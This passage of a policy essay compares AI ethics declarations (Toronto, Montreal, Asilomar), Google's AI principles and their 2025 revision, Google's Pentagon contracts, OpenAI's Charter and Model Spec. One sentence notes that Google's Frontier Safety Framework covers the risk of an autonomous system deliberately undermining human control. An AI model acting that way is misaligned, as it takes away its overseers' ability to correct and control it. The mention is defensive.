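3. **Disclose.** It publishes the risks it found and what it did about them. This may include technical specifications and samples of the training data.

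The Toronto Declaration says that anyone whose rights a system violates must have access to an effective remedy. Companies should set up visible complaints processes, subject to appeal and judicial review. States should specify who is legally responsible for a decision and provide reparation, which can include compensation. A victim's right to a remedy does not depend on finding someone at fault, so the declaration largely avoids the gap left by Montreal's clause on harm for which nobody is to blame.

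The Toronto Declaration is this detailed because its scope is narrow. Its 59 paragraphs mostly concern one right and one family of technology, while Montreal's ten principles also cover animals, carbon emissions, monopolies and robots that imitate people. Human Rights Watch's *Toronto Declaration* (2018) acknowledged that other rights, including privacy and the right to life, needed more work.

### A welfare agency buys a fraud detector

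Suppose a welfare agency buys a model that flags claimants for investigation. The three statements would require quite different things of it.

| Issue | Toronto | Montreal | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | The agency investigates the model for discrimination and requires due diligence from the vendor | Citizens can deliberate on the system's aims and limits; the vendor tests it before sale | No specific step |
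| Unequal treatment | The agency must not use a tool with discriminatory outcomes | Developers must not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination | The system should be compatible with human dignity and rights |
| Openness | The agency discloses and explains its use, and independent reviewers can audit it | Everyone can see the code, unless misuse would be seriously dangerous | People should be able to find out why a system caused harm |
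| A wrongly flagged claimant | Effective remedy, possibly with compensation | Plain-language justification and a human final decision | An auditable explanation, but only in judicial decisions |

Toronto gives the agency the clearest instructions for buying the system and gives the claimant the most help afterwards. Montreal is stricter about disclosing the code, which could help fraudsters learn how to avoid a flag. Toronto's audits would largely prevent this because reviewers can examine a system without publishing it. Toronto's ban on black boxes in high-risk contexts might also rule out the model altogether, but the declaration does not define "high-risk", and the agency could argue that a flag only starts an investigation.

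None of the three texts specifies how to measure discrimination, and the choice of measure can determine whether a system counts as discriminatory. For example, the agency's model might screen 1,000 native-born claimants, 100 of whom are committing fraud, and 1,000 immigrants, 50 of whom are. If it catches 80% of fraudsters in each group and wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants, it flags 80 fraudsters and 90 honest people among the native-born, so 53% of those flags are wrong. Among immigrants it flags 40 fraudsters and 95 honest people, so 70% are wrong. Honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but flags on immigrants are much less reliable. Making flags equally reliable for both groups would make other error rates unequal, because the groups have different rates of fraud. Toronto's ban on discriminatory outcomes applies to this agency, but a court or regulator would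 have to decide which inequality violates it.

### Do the declarations leave ethics to experts?

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark compared the Montreal and Toronto declarations with five other public statements on ethical AI. These came from OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (a group founded by large technology firms), the Center for Humane Technology, a research community on fairness in machine learning, and Axon, a supplier of police equipment. The researchers used frame analysis, which looks for the assumptions that make some problems and solutions seem natural and leave others out. The lead author annotated the statements and developed a set of themes, and the other two reviewed them.

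All seven statements treated AI as a universal concern, but on different grounds. The Montreal Declaration appealed to a biological community, "all human beings" or even "all sentient creatures", and the Toronto Declaration appealed to human rights law. Montreal's appeal includes animals, which human rights law leaves out, but gives them no equivalent of the courts and complaints bodies that hear human rights claims.

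Greene and colleagues mainly criticised the statements for leaving ethics to experts, chiefly technical experts and secondarily lawyers. They also objected that the statements treat AI's arrival as inevitable, so that people may debate how to build a system but hardly ever whether to build it. They credited the Toronto Declaration as the only statement that suggested not building a system, but criticised it for softening this to "should consider not deploying".

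The sample by Greene and colleagues ended in May 2018, so they read Toronto's launch text and Montreal's draft. Their criticism of "consider" was fair at the time, and Toronto's drafters later removed the word. But Greene and colleagues were wrong to write that Toronto set no other red lines for states or companies. The launch text already required states to refrain from using discriminatory tools and to keep black-box systems out of high-risk contexts.

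The charge about experts fits the Toronto Declaration's drafting well. Specialists wrote the text and other specialists edited it, and people subject to welfare or policing algorithms took part, if at all, through organisations that spoke for them. The charge applies less to the content, because the suggested safeguards for public systems include giving potentially affected groups "decision-making power" in design, testing and review, which is more than consultation.

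The charge is too simple in Montreal's case, because Greene and colleagues describe its membership without mentioning the public workshops. Academics still had the final say, and the clause on citizens' deliberation doesn't give anyone a veto. Greene and colleagues compared the statements unfavourably with movements such as workplace democracy, and both declarations fall short by that standard.

### What the legal route had achieved by 2026

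The largest legal development since 2018 is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* calls the treaty the first internationally binding legal text on the subject. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each country can choose how to address the risks from other companies. The treaty therefore leaves a gap between states and companies, as the Toronto Declaration does.

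Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* reported that 16 countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention after a year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania had also signed by June 2026, according to the Dutch government register Overheid.nl (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Canada signed in February 2025 but had not ratified. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The Dutch register gave no date of entry into force for the EU, which implies that the convention was not yet in force in mid-June 2026.

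In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag people at risk of committing benefit fraud. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify. It recognised a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants, but decided the case on privacy. The ruling supports the Toronto Declaration's position that existing law can stop an algorithm. It also shows a drawback of the declaration's focus on equality, because the declaration mentions privacy only briefly.

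Neither the treaty nor the judgment is evidence that the Declaration had much influence. Amnesty International and Access Now credit it with helping to put human rights at the centre of debates about AI. The Toronto Declaration's *Supporting material* lists the Council of Europe's AI work among later texts, "many of which borrow from or mention" the Declaration, but doesn't specify which ones or what they borrowed. The Declaration also borrowed from the Council of Europe, citing a 2018 recommendation in its passage on due diligence. The 2021 primer calls for equality requirements in public purchasing and independent audits before deployment, much as the Declaration does, but both rely on the same body of law.

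Enforcement remains uneven. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has not ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, so each of the two leading AI powers is not a party to a treaty the Declaration relies on. Even where the law applies, people cannot challenge discrimination they do not know about. In September 2026 the Council of Europe announced a tool it had funded to help detect algorithmic discrimination and find redress (*How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?*, 2026).

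The Toronto Declaration does not deal with long-term risk. Writing in OpenGlobalRights, Amnesty warned that dystopian and utopian visions of AI would "distract us from addressing the real risks", much as Dan Weld had objected to Asilomar's discussion of superhuman AI. The right to life is a possible starting point for addressing long-term risk under human rights law. The launch text listed it among the rights that AI affects, but the revised list omits it. Risk assessment, outside audits and a duty not to deploy could apply to a system capable of mass harm, though the right to a remedy would be of little use if no one survived to claim it.

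## Corporate principles and how long they lasted

The Toronto Declaration treats respect for human rights as a responsibility that companies have whether or not they accept it. A company that publishes its own principles, by contrast, decides what to promise. It can apply those principles directly because it controls its products and contracts, but it can also change them without anyone else's approval. Google published a list of AI uses it would refuse in June 2018 and removed the list six years and eight months later.

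### The staff protest and Google's principles

In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of selecting targets, according to Fortune (2026). In April thousands of employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that dozens of workers resigned in May, while Fortune later reported "several" resignations. Google then said it would not renew the contract.

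Google announced its principles about a week later, on 7 June, and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. They set seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit these principles. Google also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

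- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would accept a material risk if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- technologies for surveillance that breaks international norms;
- technologies meant for something that international law or human rights principles forbid.

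The item on overall harm is a cost-benefit test, although it appears in a list of refusals. The item on weapons leaves it unclear whether Project Maven would be allowed. Software that labels objects in drone footage is meant for analysis, but it arguably facilitates injury if an officer uses the labels to choose a target. Google added that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

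Google's announcement mentions no outside authors or public consultation. Its employees had influenced the company through protest, and their effect is easier to demonstrate than that of the citizens in Montreal's workshops, because Google gave up a contract. The employees had this influence because Google needed their work, while people who might appear in the drone footage had no influence.

The two texts overlap on bias, safety, privacy and accountability. Google's principles omit much of the rest of the declaration, including animal welfare, monopolies, working conditions and the environmental cost of computing. They are also vaguer about openness. The Montreal Declaration would give public authorities access to private code, whereas Google promised "appropriate transparency" about its use of data. The words "appropriate" and "appropriately" appear six times in the principles, and Google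 decides what they mean each time.

Google's text was stricter on weapons, however. Montreal allows AI in weapons as long as a human makes the decision to kill, and Asilomar only opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons. Google promised not to build weapons at all, though its promise covered only one company. None of the three commitments was enforceable. The closing passage of Google's text, "AI for the long term", is about taking a long view in business and does not mention catastrophic risk.

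### The revision of February 2025

In 2024 nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, signed a letter urging Google to drop its military contracts. TIME reported that they considered the contracts a violation of Google's own AI rules. Because Google had published its principles, the employees could hold it to specific commitments.

Early the next year Google removed the list of AI applications it had said it would not pursue. Senior vice president James Manyika and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, announced new principles in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). These have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The announcement does not mention the old list, but SiliconANGLE (2025) confirmed its removal.

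Parts of the list survived in weaker form. Google still commits to assessing whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to staying consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Nothing replaced its specific refusals to work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. Quartz quoted a new commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", but Google did not promise to withhold a system when the risk is too high, which human rights due diligence under the Toronto Declaration would require.

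Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the change. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They thought that democracies should win it and that companies should work with democratic governments to support national security.

The argument from competition explains why Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in particular. The spread of AI and of common frameworks might justify shorter principles, but it does not explain that choice. According to the argument from competition, if rival states will build military AI anyway, a company that refuses to help a democracy may only weaken it. This assumes that the government will use the technology acceptably, or that other institutions will restrain it. In *Why I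 Left Google DeepMind*, Turner replies that a company can work with Western democracies to compete with China without giving in to every demand from the US administration. This seems at least partly right, since a supplier can refuse particular uses and still sell its technology for others.

On the same day that it reduced its promises about what its customers could do, Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks from its most capable models. The update covers the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control.

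### Google's military work in 2026

In April 2026 Google amended a Pentagon contract to make its Gemini models available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They warned that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

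The Decoder reported that, under the contract, the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful government operations, and legal experts considered the safeguards ineffective. A Google spokesperson described the deal as an extension of an existing agreement and said the company still held that AI should not be used for either purpose.

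Google did turn down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The Next Web described Google as distinguishing between providing tools and building weapons.

The 2018 list drew a similar line. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. The classified deal might therefore have passed the old test for weapons, though a system designed to command drone swarms would probably have failed it. The larger change is in what Google can check. In 2018 it promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications", which is hard on a network where it cannot see what the customer is doing.

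Google (2026) said in its progress report that the principles it had updated in 2025 continued to guide its work. Turner reports Hassabis insisting that the principles "haven't changed". The published wording has changed since 2018, so his claim is false if he meant the wording, but he may have meant the values behind it.

The protests continued in May, when DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognise two unions, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The Communication Workers Union said the staff wanted to end Israeli and US military use of Google's AI. Collins's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contract in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, also resigned in October. Biddle's *Google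 DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) quotes her view that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Her objection would apply even to a contract with strict safeguards.

None of this had the effect of the 2018 petition. Far fewer people signed the 2026 letter, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon had other suppliers.

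### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 is unusual among company texts because it is mainly about long-term risk. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

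Two developers who each fear losing to the other have a reason to cut safety work. The promise would remove that reason by having one join the other. Asilomar's principle on avoiding races has the same aim but specifies no action. The Montreal and Toronto declarations contain nothing similar.

Yet OpenAI would apply the test itself. Even if it put a rival's chance of success at 60%, it could decide that the rival was not value-aligned, or that OpenAI was closer to AGI. The clause also works best with one clear leader. If three companies each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, the Charter, which leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", would not determine which of them OpenAI should help.

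OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the clause as a working safeguard, listing it with the cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

By 2026 the status of the promise was unclear. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman did not say he was withdrawing the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. Also in June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI has most likely stopped relying on the promise without formally cancelling it. This fits poorly with Altman's commitment in *Our principles*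 to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change.

The closest new wording is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This allows for a pause, but it doesn't specify what would trigger one, and it doesn't require OpenAI to give up the lead. The view of power has also changed. Under the Charter, OpenAI might have put its resources behind a single leading project, whereas Altman now compares AGI to a "ring of power" and wants to share the technology so widely that nobody controls it.

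### How company texts differ from the rest

Companies other than Google and OpenAI have also made joint commitments. Under the tenets of the Partnership on AI, for example, members pledge to seek broad benefits from AI and to oppose uses that would violate international conventions or human rights.

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, compared 112 documents from January 2016 to July 2019. Public bodies wrote 54 of them, private organisations 26, and non-governmental organisations (including universities) 32. Two researchers separately scored each document on 25 ethical topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantive treatment, and then settled their differences.

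Private-sector documents covered 12 topics on average, compared with 16.6 for public-sector documents and 15.5 for NGO documents. About three-quarters of the private-sector documents came from a closed process, such as a small committee within one organisation, while about half of the public-sector documents came from a highly participatory process. One in five private-sector documents went beyond a cursory mention of law, compared with one in three NGO documents and more than half of public-sector documents.

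Private documents also had a lower average score across all 25 topics, 0.76 against 1.02 for each of the other groups. The average was lower because companies covered fewer topics, though in similar depth. An average of 0.76 over 25 topics is 19 points, or about 1.6 for each of the 12 topics covered, compared with about 1.5 for public-sector documents.

Length may explain some of the gap, since private documents averaged 14 pages, public ones 39 and NGO ones 46. Schiff and colleagues also looked for evidence of participation only in the documents, so they would have missed consultations that the documents did not describe. Their categories are broad too. The highest participation score covers any text that many people helped to write, so Montreal's library workshops and Asilomar's invitation-only conference could both qualify.

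Companies favoured topics such as bias and transparency, which they can claim to fix with better engineering. This is consistent with self-interest, because an engineering fix doesn't require changing the business model. Governments had interests too, and their documents put more weight on economic growth and unemployment than the others did. These documents often treated ethics as a side issue or even an obstacle to innovation. AGI and existential threats were among the least discussed topics in the collection, and most documents that mentioned them described the concern as uncertain or unrealistic. OpenAI's Charter and the Asilomar principles were exceptions.

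### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

A narrow text could still be useful if companies followed it. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that companies lack the conditions that make principles work in medicine. He chose medicine for the comparison because AI principles had converged on something close to its four classic principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just.

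Doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal duty to serve it. An AI developer's main duty is to shareholders, and the people a system affects may want something quite different from what the company that buys it wants. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to stricter rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many fields and may never see the harm they cause.

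Medicine also has working methods for applying its principles, including ethics committees and a body of earlier cases, while AI developers mostly have to decide for themselves what a word like "fairness" requires. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a review of earlier research which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation makes the code part of its culture and enforces it.

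The argument explains much of what happened at Google. Mittelstadt saw some cause for hope in the staff protests there, but thought it unacceptable for the public to depend on employees' consciences. Eight years after the Maven petition, employees objected again and Google signed anyway. OpenAI tried to supply the missing duty in its Charter, which states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But the Charter gives people no way to enforce that duty, whereas a patient can sue a doctor.

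Medicine once lacked most of these conditions. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Mittelstadt compared a field with centuries of practice to one whose principles were mostly less than three years old, so his argument shows only that AI principles were not yet enough.

Of the other statements, Asilomar is the one to which Mittelstadt's objections apply most strongly. Its 90% rule favoured wording that people with different aims could all accept, and he warned against mistaking this sort of compromise for agreement on what to do. Montreal has more specific clauses, but no committee interprets them and no one loses a licence for ignoring them. Dilhac's comparison with the Helsinki Declaration therefore depends on institutions that AI does not have. Mittelstadt's objections apply least to Toronto,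 because courts already interpret the human rights law it relies on, though its demands on companies are harder to enforce.

### Principles as a first step towards law

Mittelstadt allowed that AI ethics could count as a success if it led to regulation that gave developers clear duties towards users and the people whose data they process. Some early evidence suggested this could happen. Schiff and colleagues found that government documents were often meant to prepare for regulation, and that some, including Spanish and Maltese strategies, cited principles from NGOs. A public statement can also establish a vocabulary and reveal disagreements before legislators have to write binding law.

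Principles may delay legislation because, as Mittelstadt pointed out, companies that commit to self-regulation give policymakers a reason not to act. This risk is greater with Google's principles, which asked for no legislation, than with the Montreal Declaration, which was offered as groundwork for legislation, or the Toronto Declaration, which calls on states to regulate.

Google's contract permits "any lawful government purpose", so the customer may do whatever the law does not forbid. Company principles could once have filled some of the gaps in the law, but a company can remove its principles with a blog post, while legislators have to vote to repeal a law. Law is not a complete answer for military AI, however, because the government that makes the rules is also the buyer.

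### From company principles to model behaviour

Companies now also publish detailed documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised one of these, its Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), it is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI says it relies on values because more capable models need judgment in situations that their instructions do not cover.

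The Model Spec partly addresses Mittelstadt's complaint about methods. Developers can train a model to follow it, and outsiders can check the model's responses against the text. Nobody could test Google's 2018 promise on surveillance that way without seeing the company's contracts. But the Model Spec covers how a model behaves in use, not whether OpenAI should build a more powerful model or sell one to an army. OpenAI can also revise it alone. In October it retired much of the detailed guidance on style, though outsiders can check specific rules more easily than values such as care.
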